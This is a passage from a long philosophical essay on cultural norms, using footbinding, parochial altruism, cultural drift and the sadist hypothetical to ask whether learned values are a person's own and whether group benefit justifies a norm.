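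Correcting such mistakes isn't always enough. For about a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet so tightly that the bones broke. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that families were caught in a convention of the marriage market, in which men expected wives to have bound feet. Parents could hate the practice, and know that their neighbours hated it too, but still bind their daughters' feet, because if they alone stopped, their daughters might never marry.

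Mackie's account also explains how families could abandon footbinding. Reformers told people that the rest of the world didn't bind feet, and explained the advantages of natural feet. They also founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise is the important one because it gives the members' daughters potential husbands. If ten families, each with a son and a daughter, make both promises, each girl has nine possible husbands outside her own family. Members also have a reason to recruit other families, because each new one gives their children more choice of spouse. On this account, a practice can last for centuries and then collapse within a generation. In Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, 99% of the girls born before 1890 had bound feet, but the practice had disappeared among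 those born after 1919.

The speed of the change fits Mackie's account, but the economy was changing too. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed elderly village women and concluded that binding had kept young girls sitting at spinning and other handwork, and that it declined when factory-made textiles made this work unprofitable. If so, families gained their daughters' labor from binding as well as marriage prospects, and the pledges may have contributed less to its decline than the factories did. The two explanations are compatible, since a family that no longer needed its daughter's spinning would still have worried about finding her a husband.

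Neither case supports the claim that a norm that everyone follows must help the group. In Riyadh, most of the men who seemed to uphold the norm didn't agree with it. On Mackie's account of foot-binding, obedience shows only that whoever stopped first would have been worse off.

### Norms that help the group by harming others

Some norms help a group win by making its members better at fighting. The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) used a computer model to study how altruism towards one's own group and hostility towards outsiders could have evolved together. They called the combination parochial altruism.

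Each person in the model is either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant or parochial. Altruists help their group even though doing so leaves them worse off. Tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with other groups, while parochial people are hostile to outsiders and miss those gains. Only people who are both parochial and altruistic risk their lives fighting for their group. Groups with more fighters tend to win wars, and the winners' children replace the losing group's dead.

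Suppose two groups have 20 members each. Ten members of the first group are parochial altruists, and the second group has none. The first group attacks the second and loses two fighters, but it wins and takes the second group's land. Its 18 survivors then have enough children to fill both territories.

| Share of parochial altruists | Before the war | After it |
|---|---|---|
| In the winning group | 50% | 44% |
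| In the whole population | 25% | 44% |

Like the cooperators in the two imaginary villages, the fighters become less common within their own group but more common overall. In Choi and Bowles's simulations, neither altruism nor parochialism did well alone. Altruists who wouldn't fight made sacrifices for others but won no wars, and parochial people who wouldn't risk their lives gave up trade and got nothing in return. The two traits could spread together because hostility led to wars and altruism helped groups win them. The simulated populations tended to settle either into frequent war with many parochial altruists or into peace with mostly tolerant, selfish people.

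The model shows only that human kindness and hostility could share an origin. The result depends on how often early humans fought and how many died, which archaeologists still dispute. The model also concerns inherited traits, although norms of loyalty and courage could spread in the same way. The Kenyan herders' raiding norms are a close parallel. But the Rendille's cooperation with the Samburu shows that loyalty to one's own group doesn't always come with hostility to outsiders.

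A norm can also raise a group's total wealth at the expense of some members. If a labour duty leaves each of 10 servants 5 units poorer and each of 90 other people 1 unit richer, the group gains 40 units in total. Such a group might well outcompete its neighbours, and a historian who judged the duty only by the group's wealth or army would count it as a success.

Norms like these may benefit the group. An outsider who loses cattle or a servant who loses 5 units can accept that they do and still see no reason to want them to survive.

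### Has selection become too weak?

The economist Robin Hanson worries that groups no longer compete enough to remove their bad norms, and he calls the result cultural drift. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that cultures stay adapted only if they vary enough and face enough selection to keep up with changes in their surroundings and in their own norms. Three hundred years ago, he thinks, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them slow to change. War, famine and disease hit them often, and neighbours replaced those that failed. Since then, nations have absorbed most of these cultures, and their elites have come to share a single culture. Cultures now rarely die, because of peace, wealth and medicine. Meanwhile the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

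A simple model shows the logic. Let *x* be the distance between a norm and the version that would suit a society best. In each generation a random change *e* of typical size 1 moves the norm, and selection removes a share *s* of the existing gap:

*x*′ = (1 − *s*)*x* + *e*.

If selection halves the gap between a norm and its best version each generation, the norm typically stays about 1.2 steps from that version. Without selection, it is typically 5 steps away after 25 generations and 10 steps away after 100. Both distances grow if the random changes are larger or the best version keeps moving.

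Hanson thinks business innovation is as fast as ever, because businesses can try out new technology one at a time. But he is concerned about norms that individuals can't easily change alone. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, which outlines a talk he gave in 2024, reports that he draws a parallel with biology, where he thinks selection between species matters more than selection within them.

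His main example is the fall in birth rates. If it continues, he expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to stop. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, would eventually take over. A group of 400,000 people that doubled every 20 years would pass eight billion in less than 300 years, but only if it kept nearly all its children as members and never adopted smaller families.

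Birth rates have fallen, but calling this maladaptive requires saying who is worse off. Having one child instead of five leaves fewer copies of the parents' genes, yet many parents prefer it. Hanson replies that people who want to achieve anything through their descendants need descendants. That is a good answer for people with such aims, but others can pass on what they care about through students, readers and converts, as the healer with thirty apprentices did.

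Hanson's other examples include mental illness, drug addiction, too much regulation and overspending on education and medicine. He doesn't measure how much weaker selection contributes to any of these, and each has other possible causes. One reader argued that much of what he calls drift is people giving up irrational norms that their societies no longer need. The end of foot-binding could be an example, since families abandoned it through persuasion, pledges and economic change, rather than being replaced by a rival people. The model above also leaves out people's ability to notice that a norm is harming them and change it. But in Riyadh, most of the men already disagreed with the norm, and many still followed it.

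Hanson may also exaggerate how uniform the world has become. The four herding peoples in Kenya still differ sharply in their norms, even though they live side by side. He might answer that they have little influence on the elites he has in mind.

If Hanson is right, people should be less confident that a recent norm is good for their society just because it is popular. Older norms survived harsher selection, but under different conditions, and some survived because they helped people kill or exploit their neighbours. Hanson accepts that bringing back poverty, war and disease to strengthen selection would cause severe harm.

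## Tests of whether a value is a person's own

A norm's effects on people aren't enough to tell whether it is their own. Most of the men in Riyadh who seemed to uphold the norm against women working disagreed with it, while many people in Trier sincerely feared witches and wanted courts to hunt them. Both norms did harm, but only the second seems to have expressed what its followers valued.

Ownership matters because people usually respect a choice on the assumption that the preferences behind it are the person's own. John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, observes that judgements about someone's welfare depend on this assumption, as do the moral and political theories based on those judgements. Suppose a woman gives her share of the family land to her brother because she believes that sons should inherit. A lawyer who carries out her wishes may be respecting her, or only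 the people who taught her that belief.

Philosophers and forum commenters have tried to decide whether a value is a person's own by asking where it came from, whether the person feels drawn to it, whether they approve of it on reflection, and whether they would keep it if they knew how they had acquired it.

### Origin

On the simplest test, a value is foreign to the person who holds it if it came from other people. The best argument for this test is that people may teach a value for reasons that have nothing to do with the learner's good. For example, a father may teach obedience because he wants a quieter house. The psychologist Keith Stanovich takes this worry further in his book *The Robot's Rebellion*. According to the forum review *Stanovich, ‘The Robot’s Rebellion’ (mini-review)*, he describes humans as hosts for two replicators, genes and memes, and wants people to use reasoning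 to pursue their own goals instead of serving the replicators.

Stanovich's version contains the main reply, because it treats genes the same way as memes. *Has the Self “Free Will”?*, an essay on moral responsibility, points out that people don't choose the impulses they inherit and only partly control their surroundings. If a lack of choice makes a value foreign, then hunger and love for one's children are as foreign as table manners, and nobody has any values of their own.

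Whether a trait comes from genes or memes is a poor guide to what a person cares about. One commenter under the review argued that people are hosts to their memes, as they are to their gut bacteria, whereas their genes are more like a part of them. But a man may most want to lose a violent temper that runs in his family, and he would consider his native language his own even though he learned it entirely from other people.

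Adults don't have a set of values free of culture to fall back on either. The same commenter listed the sources of a person's desires as genes, memes, pathogens, the environment, chance, decay and manipulation by others, and doubted that anyone should want to identify with such a mess. Another replied that people also learn values from their own experience, which gives them a source of values other than genes and memes. The way Byrnes's 12-year-old arranges her pillows is a value of this kind, but few important values are. A woman may find out for herself that she loves teaching, but other people invented schools, taught her the subject and told her that helping children learn is admirable.

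A reader of *Human Values ≠ Goodness* asked whether Wentworth wanted people to return to feelings less shaped by culture. The reader imagined trying this and expected to end up with something very crude, which they would refuse to follow.

The origin test also gives odd results for desires that nobody taught. A heroin addict's craving comes from what the drug does to his body, so it would count as his own, while the honesty he was taught would not. If a father benefits from his son's obedience, that is a good reason to examine the rule that sons should obey, but it doesn't show whether the son has come to value the rule.

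### Felt pull

Wentworth avoids these problems by looking only at what a person feels now. As he conceded to Byrnes, a learned value counts once it triggers the right feelings. He wanted to separate real values from cases where people act as if they valued something because others told them to, or because they had argued themselves into thinking they should. The best argument for his test is that people can't easily produce such feelings at will, whereas they can talk themselves into claiming almost any value. A medical student who often calls medicine her vocation but has never looked forward to seeing a patient might learn something from this test.

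The reader who endorses helping sick friends but finds the shopping annoying is a counterexample, unless the errand is only a means to something the reader does long for. Another commenter said a value can feel bad to think about when keeping a commitment means giving up something they had been looking forward to. Even ordinary wanting need not come with a feeling the person can notice, as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses the term in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971).

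*Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* put a darker case to Wentworth. A man gets great pleasure from torturing animals, but his parents and everyone else taught him that it is wrong. The question was whether Wentworth's view implies that the man should follow their teaching only where this lets him torture more animals in the long run. Wentworth first gave a practical reason for restraint: other people hate to see animals suffer, and the man would probably want to keep them as friends. He then accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, by their own values they should torture lots of them. He thought people resist this conclusion mostly because they want their own values to be the one true universal good.

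The staff member who featured the essay agreed that torture might well be among the sadist's values, and added that people with opposite values might have to fight the sadist. Another commenter wanted to offer the sadist simulated torture and prevent real torture.

These answers are less shocking if they concern only whether cruelty is the sadist's own value. It can be his own and still be wrong, so the sadist is a better objection to Wentworth's advice to follow one's values than to his test of ownership. But the test has trouble distinguishing between two men who enjoy cruelty equally, one who would torture animals every weekend if he could get away with it and one who is appalled by his own pleasure and stays away from animals. If felt pull means longing, as Wentworth first describes it, both men have the same value. If he counts the second man's horror as a feeling too, he still has to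 explain why it should outweigh the pleasure.

The sadist example came with the caveat that such cases probably cannot refute anyone. In philosophy, a critic can usually show only that an idea has implications most people find hard to believe, and someone willing to accept those implications can keep the idea. A reader replied that accepting them is less impressive in ethics than elsewhere, because reactions such as repugnance are a large part of the evidence. That seems right. A theory of values that sets aside people's strongest reactions needs other evidence, and Wentworth's main evidence is also a feeling.

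Some people came to yearn for communism, and Wentworth counted that longing among their actual values. He saw no particular reason for them to undo the change once it had happened. He compared the change to heroin, which people can already use to overwrite their values.

But many addicts do want to undo it. The answer also cannot distinguish persuasion from capture. One woman might join the party after years of reading and argument, and another after interrogators have broken her down until she loves it. If they now feel the same longing, they pass the test equally well.

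Felt pull may also favour values with immediate appeal. One commenter argued that abstract values, such as being consistent or open-minded, produce weaker feelings because people have to think before they notice that something violates them. Someone who always follows the stronger feeling may reinforce concrete desires for years and gradually lose their abstract values, without ever feeling bad about it.

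### Reflective endorsement

Another commenter challenged Wentworth to distinguish a heroin addict who hates his addiction, in a society that condemns heroin, from a gay man who hates his attraction to men, in a society that condemns it. Both feel a strong pull and hear from everyone around them that it is bad, so the two men look the same under Wentworth's two categories. The commenter thought any good account of values should tell them apart. To show that the argument didn't depend on approving of gay relationships, the commenter said it works just as well with a sexual fetish that they think society should stigmatize.

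The commenter's own explanation was that the men differ in what they want to want. In this view, the addict correctly believes that he wants to be free of his craving, while the gay man mistakenly believes that he wants to be free of his attraction.

Frankfurt gave the classic account of wanting to want. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving so that he can understand them, without wanting to take the drug. Frankfurt is more interested in people who want a particular desire to move them to act. He calls this wish a *second-order volition*, and the desire that actually moves someone their *will*.

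He illustrates the idea with three addicts who can't resist the drug. The unwilling addict fights his craving and always loses. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it began to fade. The wanton may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he never cares which of his desires wins. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and in a literal sense both desires are his. But he makes the desire to refrain more truly his own by siding with it, which is why he can say that a force other than himself makes him take the drug.

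This fits the sick friend well. The reader wants the principle of helping, rather than the annoyance, to decide what they do, so helping is their own value even though they probably learned it. Frankfurt doesn't require people to be the source of their desires. He considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted, and concludes that both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. Second-order volitions don't have to be moral or carefully considered. Some people are kind when they want to be kind, without thinking about it.

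Watson (1975) objected in *Free Agency* that a second-order volition is just one more desire. Adding it to a conflict between desires doesn't explain why it, rather than one of the others, should count as the person's own. The unwilling addict might also wish he could stop minding his addiction, and might not care which of these higher-order wishes prevails. Frankfurt had already suggested that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing decisively to a desire, after which no question about higher levels remains. Watson found this arbitrary because Frankfurt only stipulated that the series stops.

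Watson distinguished valuing from desiring. To value something is to judge it good or worthwhile, and people can desire things that they don't value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and aims that they would describe, in a calm and honest moment, as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Values also have to motivate people, so someone who pays lip service to a value but is never inclined to act on it doesn't hold it.

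Watson also applied the distinction to upbringing. A man may feel guilty at the thought of moving away from his family, or recoil from divorce although he sees no reason to stay married. If these reactions come only from how he grew up and he doesn't judge them to be right, Watson classes them with hunger and anger, which also arise independently of judgement. They are easy to mistake for values because they come with guilt and moral language. But a woman who concludes on reflection that marriage vows should bind people does value them, even if she learned this from her parents. By Watson's test, a memetic value can therefore be a person's own if the person judges it to be right.

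The gay man is a harder case for both philosophers. Like the unwilling addict, he doesn't want his desire to move him. He also resembles a man in one of Watson's examples, who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. If the gay man sincerely believes what his society has taught him, both accounts seem to imply that the condemnation is his own and the attraction isn't.

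To reach the opposite result, the commenter has to show that the man is mistaken about what he wants to want. One way to check is to ask what objection he would still have to his desire if nobody disapproved of it. The addict would still have his bad health and empty bank account as reasons to quit, while the gay man might have no objection left. This test works when the objection comes from shame, but less well when it comes from conviction, because a devout man may think that God forbids the relationship whatever his neighbours say.

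Culture supplies many of the desires people reflect on and the standards they use to do so. Byrnes's example of a man whose friends admire walkers and laugh at readers showed how this can happen without coercion. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, raises the more extreme possibility that indoctrination produced a person's higher-order desires. If so, appealing to those desires can't guarantee that a choice is the person's own.

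Feelings are sometimes a better guide to what a person values than reflection is. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman discusses Jude from Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue but is still married to Arabella. Jude breaks into a cold sweat at the thought of Sue leaving and is jealous when he sees her with another man. Yet his Christian upbringing leads him to conclude, on reflection, that he feels only a friend's concern for a relative. An observer who relied on Jude's calm account of himself would misunderstand him.

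Watson's partial answer is that people can't step back from all their values at once, because they need some of them to judge the others. The cultural origin of those standards is therefore not an objection in itself, since nobody has standards free of culture. A critic has to show that something went wrong in how a person acquired a particular standard, which requires looking at the person's past.

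### History

According to Weimer (2014), in *Autonomy and History*, it is a common view among philosophers of autonomy that a desire is a person's own only if it has the right sort of history. The right history can't be one without outside influence because, as Christman remarks, no person is self-made. In 1991 he proposed three conditions instead, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

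- they did not resist its development when they paid attention to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention;
- this lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- their reflection on the process is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Christman later shifted the emphasis from the process to the result. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, the test is whether the person would feel deeply alienated from a trait if they considered it in light of how they acquired it. Someone alienated from a trait wants to reject it and feels it as an outside constraint. Christman doesn't require wholehearted approval, since most people live with some inner conflict and can accept parts of themselves with some irony.

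In one of his examples, a woman devoted to revolutionary activities discovers that she is devoted only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, she isn't autonomous in it. By contrast, a person may think their upbringing was too strict but not dislike it enough to reject how they turned out.

The newer wording suits childhood better. A boy who fought every lesson about sharing but is now glad he had them seems to fail the first of the 1991 conditions, because he resisted the value as it developed, though he passes the later test.

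The two women in the earlier example might react differently to learning how they came to yearn for communism. The one who joined the party after much reading and arguing would probably be unmoved, while the one whose interrogators had broken her down might be horrified. Christman's test also handles a case that a commenter put to Wentworth. After some bad experiences as a child, Alex came to believe that doing a certain thing would keep him safe. As an adult he realizes that this belief no longer fits his life, and he would delete it if he could, but he still feels a strong pull to do the thing. If felt pull is the criterion, doing it is one of his values, but Christman's test excludes it.

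The test has trouble with conditioning that a person still endorses after learning about it. Interrogators could train the revolutionary to love her cause and also to feel grateful for the training. Christman himself had made this objection in 1991 to a similar account by the philosopher Robert Young. Requiring a person's values to fit together wouldn't help because, as he noted, someone could manipulate an entire life coherently. His solution is to require that the imagined reflection not depend on drugs, torture or intimidation, or on an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions and reach fairly independent conclusions.

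The condition about education is hard to apply. A girl in a village where every woman had bound feet would have had few chances to question the practice. If her reflection therefore doesn't count, a large part of humanity has never owned many of its values. If it does count, the condition may exclude few people outside prisons and cults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes basic autonomy, the ordinary status of someone who can speak for themselves, from the ideal of being as free as possible from manipulation. According to the entry, any plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults, except those with debilitating conditions or in oppressive circumstances. The village girl's circumstances may well count as oppressive, so this doesn't settle whether she has basic autonomy.

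Carrying out the test can also change the result. Christman imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering how committed she is to her partner. Even if she has decided she is more committed than ever, the announcement may damage the relationship. Questioning a commitment can similarly weaken it within one person, so a value that fades under examination may have been the person's own until they examined it.

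Under Christman's test, a value can be a person's own no matter what it demands. He replies to critics that, for any process they say destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form their choices that way. For example, a man might enter a monastery because he wants the monks to train him in obedience. His obedience would then be his own, even though he learned it entirely from others.

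### Adaptive preferences

Desires can also have a bad history even when nobody has been manipulated. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that for Elster this adaptation isn't conscious. Wanting something he can't have is uncomfortable for the fox, and he escapes the discomfort by ceasing to want it. Such a desire is called an adaptive preference. Here "adaptive" means only that the desire has adjusted to what is available, and doesn't refer to selection.

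Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice if their situation has already shaped those wants. Judged only by his satisfaction, the fox loses nothing if others keep the grapes from him. Similarly, a girl whose school doesn't admit girls to science lessons may lose interest in science and so never complain about being excluded.

Elster separates adaptive preferences from deliberate character planning. A Buddhist who trains himself to want less also adjusts his desires to the world, but unlike the fox, he knows what he is doing and has chosen it. The distinction matters for memetic values because many norms teach people to be content with their position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* lists adaptive preferences among the cases that feminist philosophers find hardest, along with extreme deference to others and decisions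 to adopt practices that seem oppressive.

Foot-binding may have involved adaptive preferences, but people can comply with a norm without adapting their preferences to it. A mother who hated binding but did it so that her daughter could marry kept her own preference and acted under a constraint. A mother who had come to find natural feet ugly, because no respectable girl could have them, would be closer to the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Both mothers would behave the same way until the constraint disappeared. The rapid end of foot-binding in Tinghsien suggests that many families were like the first mother, although some may have changed their minds as the practice declined.

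Elster's idea excludes too much if every unnoticed adjustment means a desire isn't the person's own. A dancer whose injury ends her career may slowly lose interest in performing and come to love teaching. She never planned the change, and it spared her a good deal of pain, but few people would say that her love of teaching isn't hers. Christman's test gives a more believable answer, because the dancer could learn exactly how the change happened and still be glad of it, while the girl who lost interest in science might not be glad if she learned how that happened.

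### Five values compared

A value's results on these tests depend on who holds it and why, so the table assigns each value to a particular imaginary person.

| Value and holder | Origin | Felt pull | Reflective endorsement | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty: a shopkeeper who enjoys dealing fairly and thinks she should | Not hers | Hers | Hers | Hers, if she would keep it on learning that her parents taught it partly for their own convenience |
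| Foot-binding: a mother who finds bound feet beautiful and thinks binding is proper | Not hers | Hers | Hers, by the standards of her village | Doubtful, since she had little chance to question it |
| A fashion: Byrnes's 12-year-old, who loves giant sweatpants | Not hers | Hers | Unclear, since she may never have thought about it | Hers, unless it would put her off to learn that a company had paid the celebrities to wear them |
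| Obedience to elders: a man who obeys his father out of guilt and thinks the demands are unfair | Not his | Not his | Not his | Not his, if he would reject the habit on seeing how his father taught it |
| Addiction: a man who hates his craving for heroin | His | His | Not his | Not his, if he would disown the craving in light of how it began |

Only the origin test excludes all four learned values, and it does so by definition. Its rationale is that people don't choose what culture gives them, but the same is true of inborn desires, so this reasoning would leave nobody with any values. Under the other tests, some memetic values count as a person's own and others don't, so these tests give no reason to exclude the whole class.

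Whether a value passes these tests depends on who holds it. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because she fears losing customers fails the felt-pull test for honesty, and probably Frankfurt's and Watson's tests too. The man who asked the monks to train him passes the tests for obedience, while the guilty son fails them. We therefore can't say whether obedience to elders is a real human value without saying whose obedience it is.

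The tests' results differ most for the mother who admires bound feet. She feels the value and approves of it, so the only reason to doubt that it is her own is how she came to hold it. An outsider can't assume that she would reject it if she knew more. She might learn that other countries don't bind feet and conclude that foreigners have ugly feet. The history test depends on what she would think, and someone who answers for her may be substituting their own values for hers.

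The most useful test also depends on what someone has to decide. Suppose the unwilling addict gives a friend the key to his heroin cupboard one afternoon, asks the friend to keep it, and comes back at midnight to demand it. Felt pull is a good guide to what the addict will do if he gets the key. But if the friend wants to respect what the addict values, the calmer afternoon request is better evidence. A daughter who asks a friend to stop her from giving in to her father may deserve the same help, unless the friend talked her into resisting him.

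## Whether supporting cooperation justifies a norm

A value can be a person's own and still not be worth holding. Nor does a norm deserve support just because it helped groups cooperate and survive, although people who defend learned norms often point to these benefits. The philosopher David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Suppose that the raiding norms of the herders in northern Kenya did help some peoples outlast others. That would justify the norms only with a further premise, such as that people ought to follow whatever norms help their group survive. Few people would accept this premise, because it would also justify stealing the neighbours' cattle.

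The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* treats explaining morality and answering moral questions as separate projects, but adds that the answers to one may affect the other. Some premises seem more promising than survival alone for justifying a norm. Perhaps norms that last contain knowledge nobody can state, everyone would have reason to agree to them, or moral claims are about what makes cooperation work. Some philosophers, however, argue that the evolutionary history of our values is a reason to doubt them.

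### Tradition as evidence

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* for trusting norms that have lasted. The book's epilogue, *The Three Sources of Human Values* (1979), is a lecture he gave at the London School of Economics in 1978. In it he replied to G. E. Pugh, who recognized only two kinds of values, those people inherit through their genes and those they work out by reason. Hayek added a third source, tradition, which he considered the most important. It consists of learned rules that nobody invented and that people usually follow without understanding their functions.

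On Hayek's account, groups adopted new practices for unknown and perhaps accidental reasons. The practices that made groups prosper then spread, perhaps mostly because prosperous groups attracted outsiders. Trading with strangers, owning land privately and lending at interest all began as violations of older customs. The first moneylenders wanted profit, not to improve society, but the groups that tolerated them did better. If this is right, a custom can reflect the results of many trials that no living person remembers, and people who reject it because they see no point to it may lose something useful.

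Hayek doesn't claim that a norm is right because it has survived. He says cultural evolution is necessary for progress but may not be sufficient, and he accepts that it produces much that people dislike. Traditional rules allowed far more people to live, but he isn't sure they made individuals any happier.

G. K. Chesterton's fence, which Wentworth invoked, supports a similar caution. In the original passage, which appears in the Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Lecture 57-The Thing*, Chesterton tells a reformer who sees no use in the fence to leave it alone until he can say what it is for. Chesterton reasons that fences don't grow by themselves, so somebody must have thought this one would do some good.

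That reason doesn't apply to Hayek's customs, because nobody designed them. If Hofhuis and Boudry are right, nobody designed the combination of beliefs that kept the witch trials going either. The main reason to presume that an undesigned custom is useful is that harmful customs tend to die out, but this reason is weaker if they die out slowly. Suppose half of all new norms help a group and half harm it, and a helpful norm has a 90% chance of surviving each century. If a harmful norm has a 70% chance, about 78% of the norms that survive for five centuries are helpful. But if punishment raises that 70% to 88%, only about 53% are helpful, and a norm's age is almost no evidence in its favour.

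Long survival is therefore better evidence for norms that people could easily have dropped than for rules that powerful people imposed on others. *Moral Teleology*, a book about moral progress, argues more optimistically that certain mechanisms consistently push societies towards moral improvement. Even if that is true, we need some standard other than survival to recognize an improvement.

Hayek lets people reject a traditional rule only if it conflicts with the rest of their moral beliefs, not just because they dislike it or can't find a justification for it. This fits poorly with his own account of history, in which the first moneylenders broke the rules for profit. He adds that innovators win followers only if they have earned respect by keeping most of the other rules. That requirement may limit how fast morals change, but it doesn't show which changes to welcome.

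### When a norm outlives its purpose

In some fishing communities in Brazil, certain fish are taboo for pregnant women. Sterelny and Fraser (2017) note in *Evolution and Moral Realism* that these fish are near the top of their food chain and contain high concentrations of toxins. The taboo protects the women even if the beliefs behind it are badly mistaken. A reformer who refuted those beliefs and then abolished the taboo would do harm, as Hayek would expect.

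Rules of sexual purity may have outlived their purpose. The essay *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* suggests that they evolved partly to protect people from sexually transmitted diseases. Before antibiotics, according to the essay, about 10% of city-dwellers had syphilis, and up to a fifth of those infected died of it. Nobody could test a partner for infection, so it made sense to avoid people with many past partners. Tests, condoms and antibiotics now give better protection. The old rules still count someone with a hundred past partners as "impure", even if that person has no infection and is safe to sleep with.

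The disease explanation is uncertain. Europe's first well-documented syphilis epidemic broke out in the 1490s, long after Europeans had adopted purity rules, though other infections are older. The rules also usually restricted women much more than men, although men spread infections too. This fits better with Singh and colleagues' view that people enforce the rules that suit them.

If the explanation is right, the fence argument is no longer a reason to keep purity rules, because the reformer knows what they were for. Chesterton accepts that someone who has learned a custom's purpose may find that the custom no longer serves it. Hayek's test also lets people reject the rules if they believe men and women should live by the same standards.

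The essay itself notes that people who replace a custom with their own theory often miss something. Doctors once developed an intravenous fluid to feed patients whose digestive systems no longer worked. Some patients developed an unusual form of diabetes and died before doctors discovered that people need chromium, which almost any normal diet supplies but the fluid lacked. Purity rules might similarly have a benefit that nobody has identified. That possibility is a reason to change them gradually and watch what happens, but it is a weak reason to keep shaming women, which is known to cause harm.

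### Norms that everyone has reason to want

Hume's justification for norms doesn't depend on their age. He called justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property and promises, an *artificial virtue*. Parents naturally care for their children, but nobody is born with a motive to repay a loan to a rich stranger. People develop rules of justice because they benefit from them, and come to approve of them out of sympathy with everyone else who benefits. Hume didn't think being artificial made the rules arbitrary. He compared them to two men rowing a boat, who fall into a common stroke without promising to, because each gains from it as long as the other keeps it up.

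A single just act, such as returning a fortune to a miser, can do harm. The benefit comes from a whole society following the rule, so Hume compares a society that has the rule with one that doesn't. In the four-player game, everyone ends with 32 units if all contribute and with 20 if nobody does. Each player therefore has a reason to want all four to hold a norm of contributing. This is a better defence of the norm than pointing to the group's total, because everyone who has to give something up under the norm also gets something from it.

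Contractualist philosophers turn this idea into a test of right and wrong. In T. M. Scanlon's 1998 version, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. The servants in an earlier example could reasonably reject the labour duty that made them poorer, even though it raised the group's total. The owners of stolen cattle could likewise reject a norm of raiding, if outsiders have a say. Slaveholders and raiders would deny that everyone has a say, so contractualists need a separate argument about whose agreement counts.

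Hume also distinguished wanting everyone to follow a rule from having a selfish reason to follow it. His "sensible knave" agrees that society needs honesty but cheats whenever it is safe. In the game, each player would do best as the only free rider. A contractualist can reply that the knave takes an exemption he couldn't allow everyone else. This explains why his conduct is unfair but may not persuade him to stop.

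### The bargain between parents and children

In the comments on *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth's critic, apparently Kulveit, suggested that respect for elders might be a bargain across time, in which parents agree to have a child in return for respect. Nobody can make a deal before being born, so we can only ask whether the child would have accepted these terms.

Suppose that life is worth 100 units to a daughter and that respecting her parents takes away 10. She gains from this bargain, but she would also gain from one that took away 90, perhaps by making her hand over most of her wages for life. Almost any demand looks acceptable if the alternative is never to have existed. That alternative is also strange, because if her parents had turned down the bargain, she would not have existed to be worse off.

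It would be fairer to compare the demand with other terms her parents would have accepted. If they would have had her in return for the smaller sacrifice, they can't defend the larger one by saying she wouldn't exist without it. Also, by the time she can decide whether to obey, her parents have already decided to have her, and nothing she does can change that. A general norm of respect could still affect how many children other couples have. That might help explain why the norm spread, but it doesn't show that she owes her parents obedience.

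Chesterton gave a simpler argument in the essay that contains the fence. He asked why a father should feed, clothe and house his son for fifteen years if the son owes him nothing. This argument doesn't depend on a deal made before birth, because the son actually received the care. But the parents chose to have the child, who had no choice, so they arguably owed him that care whether or not he would ever repay it.

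A child could accept some version of the norm. A six-year-old doesn't know enough about traffic or fire to keep herself safe, and as an adult she will probably be glad that someone made her obey. She could also agree that grown children should treat their parents considerately, especially if she expects to have children herself. But she could reasonably reject a rule that let her parents choose her husband, because it would take a great deal from her and they could get most of what they need without it. Wentworth's suspicion that adults teach obedience for their own convenience is more plausible for the marriage rule than for rules about traffic.

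### Morality as what makes cooperation work

Some philosophers try to close the gap between "is" and "ought" by arguing that moral claims are about social life. Curry mainly uses his theory of morality-as-cooperation to explain what people call good, whereas these philosophers also want to explain what makes a moral claim true. If they are right, evidence that a norm supports the right kind of cooperation is evidence that the norm is correct.

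David Copp (1995) argues in *Morality, Normativity, and Society* that any society needs a moral code so that its members can live together successfully. His paper *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?* discusses the "Functionalist Thesis", which holds that moral claims are true because of facts about what enables people to live together, given their nature and circumstances.

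Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), regards ethics as a social technology. According to Sterelny's *Morality's Dark Past* (2012), Kitcher thinks the original purpose of moral rules was to reduce the conflicts that arise when people disregard one another's wishes. Sterelny compares this technology to fire, which people have often misused but would be foolish to give up. In Kitcher's view, a change in the rules is progress, roughly, if well-informed, unbiased people would prefer to live under the new ones. He takes moral truths to be the norms that would remain through any further series of progressive changes.

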